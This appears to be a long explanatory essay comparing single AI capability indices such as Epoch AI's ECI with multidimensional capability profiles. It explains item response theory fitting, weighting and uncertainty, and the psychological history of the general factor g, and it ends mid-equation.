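# Should AI progress be tracked on one capability scale or as multidimensional profiles?

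## What one scale and a profile each claim

AI models can write code, solve mathematical problems and interpret images, but not equally well. Researchers, companies and governments measure these abilities mainly to track how fast AI is improving and to judge when a model is dangerous enough to need safeguards. Some put all the results on a single scale, giving each model one number. Others hold that ability has several dimensions and that each should have its own figure.

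In late 2026, arguments about AI progress and about safety both relied heavily on single measures. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, the model evaluation organisation METR (2026) examined how far AI is speeding up AI research at the developer Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), gives the assessment's central conclusion as a speed, with capabilities advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025 (uncertainty range about 1.3 to 3 times). In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued that developers should use one quantity, how well a model predicts text, to compare models and inform shared safety standards. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that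 this quantity is an excellent research tool but has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they grow.

A capability index gives each model one number, computed from its scores on many tests. A prominent example is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from the research group Epoch AI. A ladder of AGI levels sorts models into stages leading up to artificial general intelligence, which roughly means AI that matches people across most intellectual work. A profile estimates each of several abilities separately, with no overall total. A risk threshold is a level of capability at which a developer or a law requires added safeguards or a halt. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of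 a model that could help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

### Order and distance

All of these are built from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks on which researchers score AI models. The forum post *a benchmark is a sensor* describes a trade-off in designing one. A test with a thousand questions of about the same difficulty can detect small differences between models near that level, but it can't separate models far above or below it. If the questions range from easy to hard, the test covers a wider range of models, but the results are noisy because there are few questions at each level. A benchmark also measures several abilities at once. For example, a software-engineering test mostly measures coding and, to a lesser degree, mathematics.

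A benchmark does little to distinguish between models that are all far too weak or too strong for it. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, point out that two early language models of very different strength would both score zero on a set of research-level mathematics problems, while two strong recent ones would both come close to full marks on an old test of common sense. A benchmark can become less able to separate strong models well before they reach full marks. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), a study of quality-adjusted AI prices, examined five benchmarks question by question and found each one least informative about the models at the top of its range.

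A gap of ten points can stand for a large difference in ability on one stretch of a benchmark and a small difference on another. The order of the models is usually more reliable than the distances between them. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) explains this using the standard classification of scales. An ordinal scale gives only the order, so a leaderboard shows that one model is better than another, "but not by how much". Stretching or squeezing an ordinal scale loses no information as long as the order stays the same. On an interval scale, such as temperature in degrees Celsius, equal steps stand for equal differences. The only changes that preserve its meaning are shifting the zero and changing the size of the unit (from *x* to *ax* + *b*, with *a* positive). A ratio scale, such as Kelvin, also has a true zero.

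The "twice" in "AI is improving twice as fast as before" is a ratio of two differences in capability. That ratio is meaningful on an interval scale, because the choice of zero and unit cancels out, but not on an ordinal scale.

Epoch AI presents its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) as an interval scale, meaning that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as a rise from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about need not move in step with the index. Its example is that, when the ECI launched, a five-point gain went with roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. Suppose three successive models score 140, 145 and 150, and the first has a time horizon of one hour. The second would then have a horizon of about two hours and the third about four. The index rises by five points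 at each step, while the time horizon rises by about one hour and then about two. The models rank in the same order on both measures, so their ranking doesn't show whether progress was steady or accelerating.

### Three models and their weights

Made-up scores can illustrate the difference between one scale and a profile. Suppose model A came out in 2024, models B and C came out on the same day in 2026, and all three took tests in coding, mathematics and vision, each marked out of 100.

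| Model | Coding | Mathematics | Vision | Plain average | Average with coding counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (2024) | 40 | 35 | 30 | 35.0 | 36.3 |
| B (2026) | 80 | 70 | 50 | 66.7 | 70.0 |
| C (2026) | 60 | 70 | 75 | 68.3 | 66.3 |

B beats A in all three subjects, by 40, 35 and 20 points, so B's total is higher whatever positive weights someone gives the subjects. One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every dimension and better on at least one. B and C both dominate A.

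B leads C by 20 points on coding, C leads B by 25 on vision, and they tie on mathematics. The plain average puts C first, but counting coding twice puts B first. The order switches when coding weighs 1.25 times as much as vision, whatever the weight on mathematics. Two profiles are incomparable when each is better on some dimension, and their overall order then depends on the weights. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) makes the same point more generally. A model's evaluation profile is a list of numbers, one per criterion, and each set of weights a user might ask for produces its own ranking of the models.

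Methods that pick a winner without openly choosing weights still tend to imply them. *When Metrics Disagree* (2026) chooses among several rules for combining metrics by first discarding every rule that another one dominates. More than one can remain, so the paper takes the one closest to an ideal point. Here the ideal point would be 80, 70 and 75, the best score on each test. B falls 25 points short of it on vision and C falls 20 short on coding, so C wins. But this comparison treats a point of vision as equal to a point of coding, which is a weighting.

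Another option is to treat each test as a voter that ranks the models. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) does this by treating benchmarking as a problem in social choice theory, the study of how to turn many individual rankings into a collective one. The vote between B and C is a tie. With three models, majority voting can even produce a cycle, in which the first beats the second on coding and mathematics, the second beats the third on mathematics and vision, and the third beats the first on coding and vision. *Beyond Arrow* shows that in many realistic cases the majority gives a consistent ranking. This result is useful to anyone who wants only an order, but the ranking doesn't show how far apart the models are.

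Weights can also change without anyone deciding to change them. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) analyses how missing scores alter each model's weights. Suppose C's developer never publishes a vision score. C's average over its two remaining tests is 65.0, so it drops behind B even though the model hasn't changed.

Changing the test has a similar effect. Suppose a harder vision test replaces the old one, and A, B and C score 5, 15 and 30 on it. Their order on vision is unchanged, but their averages, still equally weighted, are now 26.7, 55.0 and 53.3, so B has overtaken C. A weighted sum depends on the distances between scores on each test, so if a test gives only an order, the sum depends on distances that the test didn't measure.

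*Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) makes a related complaint about ratings that judges give on a scale such as 1 to 10. Leaderboards routinely treat these ratings as interval data, which can reverse an estimated effect, and collecting more data does not fix the error. Researchers nevertheless usually treat an ordinal scale as an interval or ratio scale once it has five or more levels, according to *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), which builds ability scales from rubrics with levels from 0 to 5. This convention is probably harmless for a pair like A and B, because dominance depends only on the order of scores within each test, and stretching the scores does not change that order. For B and C, the convention can determine which comes first.

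Real models specialise in this way, at least somewhat. Ho and colleagues compared each model's actual scores with those predicted from its single capability number. On a coding benchmark, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On a benchmark that involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that the two companies optimise for different things. It does not prove that the ranking of any particular pair of models reverses between the two benchmarks, since a much stronger model can score below its own prediction on images and still beat a weaker one. One would expect such reversals between models of similar overall strength.

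### Three claims that people run together

People who report AI progress as one number may be claiming that models can be ranked, that one number predicts most of their scores, or that one underlying ability causes those scores. Each claim is stronger than the one before it and can be false even when that one is true.

Any set of weights produces a ranking, so the claim that models can be ranked is interesting only if different reasonable methods produce nearly the same one. To a large extent they do. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent AI capability, compared the ECI with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Across the 53 models that appear in both, the rank correlation was 0.918, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. *Messier* (2026) built a separate scale from records of which tasks each model had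 completed, and its order correlated with the ECI's at 0.84 across 74 models.

These figures are high but leave room for considerable disagreement. If scores on both scales follow roughly bell-shaped curves, a rank correlation of 0.84 means that the two scales order about one pair of models in six differently. Both comparisons also cover many models of very unequal strength, and pairs like A and B, which any sensible method orders the same way, raise the correlation. The differences are likely to be mostly among models of similar strength, and the leading models are close together. In the data of Ho and colleagues, the top ten were within about 0.2 units of one another, or about four months of progress at the rate they estimate for the frontier.

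Saying that a single number can predict scores on individual benchmarks is a stronger claim than saying it can rank models. A decathlon total would still rank athletes even if it were no help in predicting how far each of them can throw a discus. For AI models, the single number does help predict individual scores. When Ho and colleagues compared predicted with actual scores, the number and the benchmark's own characteristics together accounted on average for 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. They had fitted their statistical model to these same scores, so this tests how well one number summarises existing results, which is easier than forecasting results on a new benchmark. The unexplained variation matters most to someone who cares about one particular ability, because a number that predicts most scores well can still be badly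 off on the one skill that makes a model dangerous.

The causal claim is that the scores rise and fall together because one thing inside the models drives them all. Epoch AI leans toward this claim when it compares its index, the ECI, to an IQ test and says the index is meant to capture "a broad, underlying capability useful across many tasks". In the paper behind the index, Ho and colleagues are more guarded. They write that their method assumes a single number can capture a model's capabilities, "which is of course not the case", and that they chose it mainly for simplicity. A single number can also predict many scores well without one ability causing them. Among children aged four to fourteen, height, vocabulary and running speed all increase together, and age predicts each of them fairly well, but no single ability produces all three. AI models from successive years could show the same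 pattern if developers improve many separate abilities at once by spending more on training.

Publishing a profile requires fewer assumptions than publishing a single score, but it still requires some. Perrier raises the possibility that no single linear scale for capability exists, because a system may excel at some tasks and lag on others, and that the best available order is a partial one, in which some pairs of systems have no rank. A profile can show that system A is below both B and C while leaving B and C unranked against each other. But someone has to decide which abilities to include, and each ability's score is one number that covers many tasks. A coding score might hide that one system is better at writing new programs and another at repairing old ones, just as a total score hides that one is better at coding and the other at vision.

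How much this matters depends on what people use the measure for. A customer who wants the best all-round model needs little more than a ranking. A researcher who fills in a missing test score from a model's overall level relies on that level to predict the score. The causal claim matters most for limiting capabilities. If one ability drove everything, a developer that held it down would also hold down the dangerous skills. But if many abilities have merely risen together, a developer could raise one of them while keeping the overall score constant. Epoch AI itself warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI score despite being very capable in its field.

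## How many test scores become one capability index

Epoch AI computes the ECI with item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models from school testing. Two pupils who sat different exams can't be compared by their marks alone, because one exam may have been harder. IRT therefore estimates the test takers' ability and the questions' difficulty together, on a common scale. In the ECI, the test takers are AI models, and whole benchmarks take the place of single questions.

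### The formula

Ho and colleagues predict the score of a model *m* on a benchmark *b* with one equation:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

C_m is the model's capability, the number that becomes its ECI, and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The predicted score is 50% when the model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. It approaches 100% as capability rises further above difficulty, and 0% as capability falls further below it. The predictions are approximate because a model that guesses on four-option questions gets about 25%, and errors in a benchmark's answer key can keep even a perfect model below 100%.

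The slope, α_b, sets how quickly the score changes around the halfway point. It is steep when a benchmark's questions are all about equally hard and shallow when they range from easy to hard. Epoch AI's *Methodology* page compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes differ.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
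|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

ARC-AGI separates models near 145 more sharply than WeirdML does, but its scores approach 100% at a lower index level. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set an index record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). At that level, the formula predicts about 91% on WeirdML and over 99% on ARC-AGI, so ARC-AGI could hardly distinguish Fable 5.2 from a stronger model.

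### Comparing models that never took the same test

The researchers know only the scores, so they have to estimate every capability, difficulty and slope from them. In the 2025 paper they used least squares. A computer starts with all capabilities and difficulties at 0 and all slopes at 1, then adjusts them to minimize the sum of the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores. A small penalty on large values keeps the estimates from becoming extreme. The fit takes a few seconds.

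A made-up example with three models and three tests, all with a slope of 1, shows how this links models that share no tests.

| Model | Easy test | Middle test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 73% | 27% | not taken |
| Y | not taken | 73% | 27% |
| Z | not taken | not taken | 73% |

With this slope, a score of 73% means a model's capability is one unit above the test's difficulty, and 27% means it is one unit below. If the easy test has difficulty 0, X has capability 1 and the middle test has difficulty 2. That puts Y at 3, the hard test at 4 and Z at 5. X and Z are therefore four units apart, although they never took the same test. Giving both models the easy test or the hard test would have helped little, since the formula predicts 99% for Z on the easy test and 5% for X on the hard one.

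Real benchmarks form similar chains. In Epoch AI's published scores, the March 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 got 92% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 1% on a mock version of the AIME, a competition for strong high-school students. GPT-5, from August 2025, got 91% on the mock AIME and 27% on FrontierMath, which contains much harder problems. None of these tests usefully measures both models, but the models released between GPT-4 and GPT-5 link the tests together.

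The difficulty estimates are least reliable for the newest, hardest benchmarks, because nearly all models score close to zero on them. The curve is flat there, so a wide range of difficulties would fit the data about equally well. Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates how hard these benchmarks are. Estimating a benchmark's slope, which is how quickly its scores change with capability, also requires overlapping results, because a single score can't show it. The researchers therefore left out any model with results on three or fewer benchmarks.

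### An arbitrary zero and unit

Adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty leaves each difference C_m − D_b unchanged, so every predicted score stays the same. Doubling all capabilities and difficulties while halving all slopes also leaves the predictions unchanged. The data therefore can't determine where zero lies or how large a unit is, so someone has to choose both. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 scored 1.60, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.81 and GPT-5 2.65. The public index rescales these values to put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which makes one unit on the paper's scale equal to about 24 ECI points.

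Whether equal steps on the scale stand for equal differences in capability depends on the assumed curve. Someone could stretch the top half of the scale, bend the curves of the hard benchmarks to match and predict exactly the same scores. The assumption that all benchmarks share one S-shape and differ only in difficulty and slope rules this out. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and it fitted about as well (R² of 0.868 against 0.864, where R² is the share of the variation in scores that the predictions account for). The choice of curve hardly affects the order of well-separated models, but it does affect whether ten points mean the same at 110 and at 150.

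### What the first index was built on

The founding paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which covers about a fifth of the 6,802 possible model-benchmark pairs. Epoch AI ran five of the benchmarks itself with a consistent setup. The other scores came from benchmark makers, leaderboards and developers, who don't always test models in the same way. When a model had results from several settings, the researchers used the highest.

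Ho and colleagues estimated 253 free parameters from these scores, or one for about every five scores. With that many parameters, a good fit to the existing data isn't surprising. As a stricter check, they hid a tenth of the scores at a time and predicted them from the rest, with a typical error of about ten percentage points. That is accurate enough to fill a gap in a table, but not to tell whether a model will score 45% or 55% on a test that matters for a particular decision.

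The R² of 0.86 for all scores together also slightly overstates how well the capability number explains the scores, because part of the variation comes from some benchmarks being harder than others. The average R² values within single benchmarks were the 0.71 and 0.81 reported above. The fit was poor on GeoBench, where models identify the country a photo was taken in. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, most models scored so low that there was little variation to explain.

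A model's residual is the gap between its actual score on a benchmark and the score its index value predicts. These residuals followed the pattern mentioned earlier, so they were not only noise. Claude models scored higher than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and several scored lower than predicted on GeoBench. Epoch AI reported a similar pattern in later data in May 2026. In most generations, Claude models had done better on software engineering than their overall index predicted and worse on mathematics, though the mathematics gap had shrunk to within one point for two recent models.

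Ho and colleagues accepted the simplification of a single number because hardly anyone had tried to combine benchmarks in this way, and they wanted to see whether the simplest version gave informative results. They concluded that it did because the ranking matched experts' impressions of the models and their estimates of algorithmic progress broadly agreed with earlier work. This is a fair defence of a first attempt, but it doesn't show that a second dimension would add nothing. Ho and colleagues suggest building multidimensional versions and note that a principal component analysis of nearly the same data had already found a second component.

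### Two different models with the same index

Suppose two new made-up models, A and B, take two tests that both have difficulty 140 and slope 0.1. A scores 88% on the first test and 50% on the second, and B scores the reverse. Because the tests have the same difficulty and slope, the formula must predict the same score on both for a given model. The prediction with the smallest squared error is the average, 69%, which corresponds to a capability of 148 for both models.

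Neither model scored close to 69% on either test. A's index would be 160 based on the first test alone and 140 based on the second. Its residuals are +19 and −19 percentage points, and B's are −19 and +19. Someone who had only the two index values would conclude that the models are interchangeable, although choosing the wrong one for either task would lower the score by 38 percentage points.

Real models can differ this much. In the scores that Epoch AI published with an earlier version of the index, eight model versions were practically tied, with index values between 138.0 and 138.6. Their scores on the mock AIME ranged from 36% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended thinking to 73% for an early version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. DeepSeek-R1 got 53% and OpenAI's o3-mini got 64%.

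Such differences can change which model comes first. In September 2026, Epoch AI scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 on its overall index. On a version of the index fitted to software-engineering benchmarks, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. A software company that relied on the overall index would have picked the model that scored lower on software engineering.

### Uncertainty after the Bayesian change

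For the makeshift error bars in the 2025 paper, Ho and colleagues moved one model's capability away from its best estimate until the fit got 5% worse, and ended the bar there. The 5% was a convention, so the probability that the true value lay inside the bar was unknown.

On 4 November 2026 Epoch AI announced a Bayesian version of the index. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry 2026, with Emilia Álvarez) lists the benefits as better-justified uncertainty estimates and direct comparisons between models. The formula is the same, but the fit now produces a range of plausible values for each quantity instead of the single best value that least squares gave.

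The calculation starts by treating every capability within a very wide range as equally plausible. The benchmark scores make some combinations of capabilities, difficulties and slopes more plausible, and a computer draws thousands of combinations in proportion to their plausibility. A model's ECI is its average capability over these draws, and its 90% credible interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The calculation also estimates a noise level for each benchmark, so erratic benchmarks have less influence than consistent ones.

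To compare two models, one can count the draws in which each is ahead. If model B leads in 3,600 of 4,000 draws, it has a 90% probability of being more capable, given the statistical model's assumptions. Checking whether their intervals overlap is a poor substitute because the errors in the two estimates are partly shared. If a test that both models took is harder than estimated, both values should rise, and the gap between them may hardly change.

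Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no interval because Epoch AI fixes their scores at 130 and 150 in every draw. The interval of any other model describes its position relative to those two.

The intervals are also calculated on the assumption that the single-number formula is correct. In the example of A and B, suppose each model took twenty more tests, half like the first and half like the second. The intervals around their shared index would narrow, even though neither model had scored near the level the index predicts on any test. A narrow interval means the index is estimated precisely, but checking how well the index describes the model still requires a profile of residuals.

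Technical choices can also affect the index. The new version describes noise with a beta distribution, which can't produce a score of exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch AI first changes perfect scores to 99.9% and zeros to 0.1%. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, reported that this choice affects the results. This is plausible because the beta distribution works with the logarithm of the odds, which rises from 4.6 at 99% to 6.9 at 99.9%. Under least squares, the same difference is less than one percentage point and barely counts. With the beta distribution, the cut-off therefore changes how strongly a perfect score raises a model's index score, and the strongest models are the most likely to have perfect scores.

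Values also change when new data arrive, because Epoch AI refits all models and benchmarks together. OpenAI's o3 had a value of about 144 in an earlier fit that covered 147 models. By September 2026, before the Bayesian change, its value was 147, with an interval from 145.3 to 148.5, though the model itself had not changed. That shift of about three points is larger than Astra's lead over Fable 5.1, so it is only safe to compare values from the same fit.

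### A weighted average and a time horizon

The Intelligence Index from the company Artificial Analysis is a weighted average of benchmark scores. With equal weights on the two tests, A and B would tie at 69 on an average too, so this kind of index hides specialisation as the ECI does. Unlike the ECI, an average counts a gain of ten percentage points on a test the same whatever the starting score. On the ECI's curve, with a slope of 0.1, going from 50% to 60% takes about 4 points of capability, and going from 88% to 98% takes about 19.

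An average is easier to check, because anyone can look up the weights and redo the calculation. But every model has to take every test, and replacing a test that is no longer useful makes new averages incomparable with old ones. A model at 60 on the old set may be at 45 on the new one. The ECI can handle both problems because it estimates difficulty. Its weights are harder to see, though, because the same benchmark can have a large effect on one model's index and almost none on another's. Under least squares, a score near 0% or 100% has little influence, since changing the model's capability would hardly change the predicted score.

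METR's time horizon uses a familiar unit, the working time of skilled people. A four-hour horizon means that the model has a 50% chance of completing tasks that take such a person four hours, though the model itself may need far less time. Human working time takes the place of the ECI's D_b as the measure of difficulty, so a task's difficulty doesn't depend on which other models have tried it. But the tasks are largely about software, so the time horizon is a narrower measure than the ECI.

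The capability index and METR's time horizons are closely related. Ho and colleagues took the models for which METR had published horizons, used about 60% of them to fit a straight line from capability to the logarithm of the horizon, and tested the line on the rest, getting an R² of 0.85. Single benchmarks mostly did worse, with a median of 0.62 among the 18 that had enough models in common with METR's data. SWE-bench Verified had a negative R², meaning it predicted worse than guessing the average for every model, even though it tests software work, as METR's own tasks do. Six benchmarks beat the index, but each of those results was based on 13 or fewer models, so it isn't clear how much combining benchmarks helps.

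The fitted equation was time horizon = exp(3.69 × C_m − 4.58). The horizon therefore doubles with every 0.19 units of capability, or about 4.5 ECI points, close to the five points that Epoch AI quotes. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5, 1.05 units, corresponds to a horizon about 48 times as long. However, both measures rose over the same few years, which would raise their correlation even if they measured somewhat different things. The correlation is good evidence that the ECI tracks general progress in software work, but weaker evidence about how two models released in the same month compare.

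### Which tests count, and how often

The makers of an index can change its results without changing any of the answers. A and B tied at 148, but suppose the first test is split randomly in half and the halves are entered as separate benchmarks. A now has scores of 88%, 88% and 50%, and B has 50%, 50% and 88%. If the difficulties and slopes stay the same, the best single predictions are 75% for A and 63% for B, which put A at about 151 and B at 145, a lead of six points for A.

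Ho and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, which arises because they use one average score per benchmark, whereas standard IRT uses the result on each question. MMLU, a general-knowledge test with about 16,000 questions, supplies one score per model, just as a far smaller test does. Using question-level results would remove the problem, since splitting a benchmark doesn't change its questions. But such results aren't available for many benchmarks, and the researchers preferred to cover a wide range of tasks.

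An index can give one subject extra weight even if nobody splits a test on purpose. If researchers publish five mathematics benchmarks and one vision benchmark, and all six go into the index, mathematics gets about five times the weight of vision. Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet saturated, and its *Overview* lists 41 of them. It leaves out ratings based on head-to-head votes, which don't run from 0 to 1. Ho and colleagues thought their own set of benchmarks probably leaned towards mathematics and reasoning. "General capability" in the ECI therefore means whatever the included benchmarks have in common. Epoch AI leaves many hacking benchmarks out of the ECI and uses them in a separate cyber index.

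Developers can also train for widely watched tests. To look for this, Ho and colleagues compared benchmarks on which leading developers had reported results with benchmarks on which they had not. Models came out 0.12 units higher on the first kind, or about three ECI points. Random splits of the benchmarks often gave differences about as large, so the result is compatible with either no effect or an advantage of a few points.

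Anthropic has its own version, the AECI, which first appeared in the documentation for its Claude Mythos Preview model. According to *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, a post by a statistical consultant, Anthropic uses the same method as Epoch AI but adds results from internal benchmarks. Because the AECI includes these extra results, its values can't be compared directly with public ECI values. Anthropic published the results only as a chart, so the consultant had to read the values off it.

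## What a general factor in test scores shows, and what it does not

Psychologists have argued since 1904 about whether one number computed from many test scores measures a single underlying ability.

In *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904), the English psychologist Charles Spearman compared the school results of boys at a preparatory school with their musical talent and how finely they could distinguish pitch. The main results came from only 22 boys. All fifteen correlations among classics, French, English, mathematics, pitch and music were positive, from 0.40 for pitch and music to 0.83 for classics and French. Psychologists have since found that scores all correlate positively in nearly every set of mental tests they have tried, a pattern they call the positive manifold.

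Spearman also noticed a pattern in the sizes of the correlations. If two tests share only one common ability, their correlation is the product of two numbers, one for how strongly each test depends on that ability. The ratio between any two columns of the correlation table should then be constant. In Spearman's table, music's correlations with French, English, mathematics and pitch are 0.69, 0.65, 0.73 and 0.61 times those of classics, which is fairly constant for so few boys. Spearman concluded that dissimilar mental activities correlate because they all depend on "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". Psychologists now call this *g*, and much of the later dispute is about whether it is one function or a group of them.

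### Extracting a factor from four tests

Suppose a thousand people take four tests, and every pair of tests correlates at 0.5. The correlation matrix is a four-by-four table with 1s on the diagonal, because each test correlates perfectly with itself, and 0.5s everywhere else.

Principal component analysis looks for the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from person to person. The analyst first rescales each test to a variance of 1, which makes the total variance 4. The squares of the weights have to add up to 1, since otherwise anyone could increase the variance just by doubling the weights. The four tests are interchangeable here, so the best weights are equal, at ½ each. The variance of the weighted sum is then a quarter of all sixteen entries in the matrix added together:

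(4 × 1 + 12 × 0.5) / 4 = 2.5

That is 62.5% of the total variance of 4. The other three components account for 12.5% each. With real tests the best weights differ. They are the entries of the matrix's first eigenvector, and the matching eigenvalue is the component's variance.

Factor analysis, a closely related method, separates what the tests share from what is specific to each. For these four tests it gives a general factor, the single statistical dimension that accounts for most of what a set of tests has in common. Each test correlates with the factor at about 0.71, because multiplying two tests' correlations with the factor (0.71 × 0.71) gives their correlation with each other, 0.5. The factor accounts for 50% of the variance and the component for 62.5% of it in the same scores, so percentages from the two methods are not directly comparable. The psychologist Ian Deary puts the general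 factor's share of the variance at about 40 to 50% when people take a varied set of mental tests.

When all the correlations are positive, a general factor of some size is mathematically inevitable (Kovacs and Conway, 2019). In this statistical sense, *g* mostly restates the fact that the tests correlate. The factor need not be large. If the four tests correlated at only 0.1, the first component would account for 32.5% of the variance, not much more than the 25% it would account for if the tests were unrelated. But a large factor can easily appear without a common cause. In *g, a Statistical Myth*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2007) generated a thousand tables of random positive correlations among five imaginary tests, and a single factor described 47% of the variance on average.

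### The same matrix without a general ability

In Spearman's explanation of the four tests, half the variance in each score comes from general ability and half from something specific to that test. Any two tests share only the general half, so their correlation is 0.5.

The psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed a different explanation. If the mind had a thousand small processes that varied independently, and each test drew on a random 500 of them, any two tests would share about 250. That is half of what each test uses, so their correlation would again be about 0.5. The correlation matrix would be the same as before, and the first component would still account for 62.5% of the variance, even though nobody would have a general ability.

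About 62 of the thousand processes would serve all four tests by chance, but producing the matrix doesn't require them. Eight processes are enough to produce it exactly, even though none of them serves every test.

| Process | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | used | used | used | – |
| B | used | used | – | used |
| C | used | – | used | used |
| D | – | used | used | used |
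| One private process per test | used | used | used | used |

Each test uses four processes, including one that no other test uses, and any two tests share exactly two. If the processes vary independently and by the same amount, the correlation between any two tests is 2/4, or 0.5.

Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, used dice to show that test scores can appear to share a general factor when none exists. He designed ten "tests" as sums of dice. Of the 145 dice, 109 counted toward only one test each and 36 toward several, but none toward more than five. Thomson and his students threw all the dice 36 times, to imitate a class of 36 boys, and applied Spearman's own check for a general factor to the totals. A value near 1 was supposed to indicate one, and the dice averaged 1.04. The design's theoretical correlations differed by only 0.016 on average from those of a design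 with a real general factor, so it would take more than a thousand people to begin to tell the two apart.

Thomson wrote that, as far as the mathematics went, the existence of general ability was "an entirely open question". It is still open in that sense. Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary (2013) found in *Measuring mental capacity* that modern versions of the two models are statistically indistinguishable, though they give radically different pictures of how the brain works.

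Evidence beyond the correlations has counted against Thomson's sampling model. *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) lists three objections from the psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck. Some very narrow tests depend heavily on *g*, although a narrow test should draw on few processes. Some tests that look unrelated correlate strongly, while repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards correlate only modestly. And brain damage sometimes destroys one specific ability, where sampling would predict a general decline. Shalizi defends Thomson's argument but notes that simulated data from the sampling model easily pass a statistical test for having only one factor, while data from real intelligence tests fail it. The simple version of the model therefore produces scores that fit a single general factor better than real scores do.

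Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, sides with Spearman and argues that Thomson tacitly reintroduced general ability, because if any process in the pool can help with any test, each process is already a small piece of general intelligence. This is a fair criticism of the random draw from one pool, but it is weaker against the design in the table, where no process helps with every test. Even in the random version, improving one of the about 62 processes that serve all four tests would barely raise the scores, because each test draws on 500 processes.

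### Separate abilities and a hierarchy

Real correlations are rarely all equal. Suppose two of the four tests are verbal and two are spatial, with correlations of 0.6 between tests of the same kind and 0.3 between tests of different kinds. The first component now accounts for 55% of the variance. A second component, which accounts for 25%, separates people who are better at verbal tests from those better at spatial ones.

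The American psychologist Louis Thurstone preferred to describe such data with several separate abilities. From the 1930s he identified about seven, including verbal comprehension, number, memory and spatial ability. The example would need two, verbal and spatial, which correlate with each other at 0.5. This description reproduces all six correlations exactly. A general factor plus a second factor for the verbal-spatial contrast also reproduces them exactly, so no amount of further data with the same correlations could favour one description over the other.

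Thurstone's abilities correlate with one another, so a second factor analysis, run on those abilities, yields a general factor above them. Most psychologists who study test scores now use a hierarchy of this kind. The best known is the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model, named after Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. Some researchers have used it as a template for scoring artificial general intelligence. Its bottom level contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as spelling or memory for digits. The next level contains broad abilities, including fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems) and crystallised knowledge (what a person has learned). Carroll, who reanalysed more than 460 data sets, put *g* at the top. Horn never accepted it, and regarded the general factor as a mixture of distinct abilities that changes with the tests included.

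### Processes that help each other or share a bottleneck

Spearman and Thomson both treated a person's abilities as fixed. Van der Maas and colleagues start instead with a child whose abilities are still developing. They use the analogy of a survey of small lakes. If the lakes with cleaner water also have more fish and more kinds of plants, factor analysis will find a general factor of lake quality. Biologists would not look for a "lake energy" behind this factor, because they know that the parts of an ecosystem affect each other.

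In the same way, a better memory helps a child to learn strategies, and better strategies make the memory more efficient. Van der Maas and colleagues call this mutualism and describe it with an equation from population biology:

dx_i/dt = a_i x_i (1 − x_i/K_i) + a_i Σ_j M_ij x_j x_i / K_i

Here x_i is the level of one mental process, a_i its rate of growth and K_i the limit it would reach on its own. M_ij is how much process *j* helps process *i*. Growth stops when the right-hand side is zero, which happens at

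x_i = K_i + Σ_j M_ij x_j

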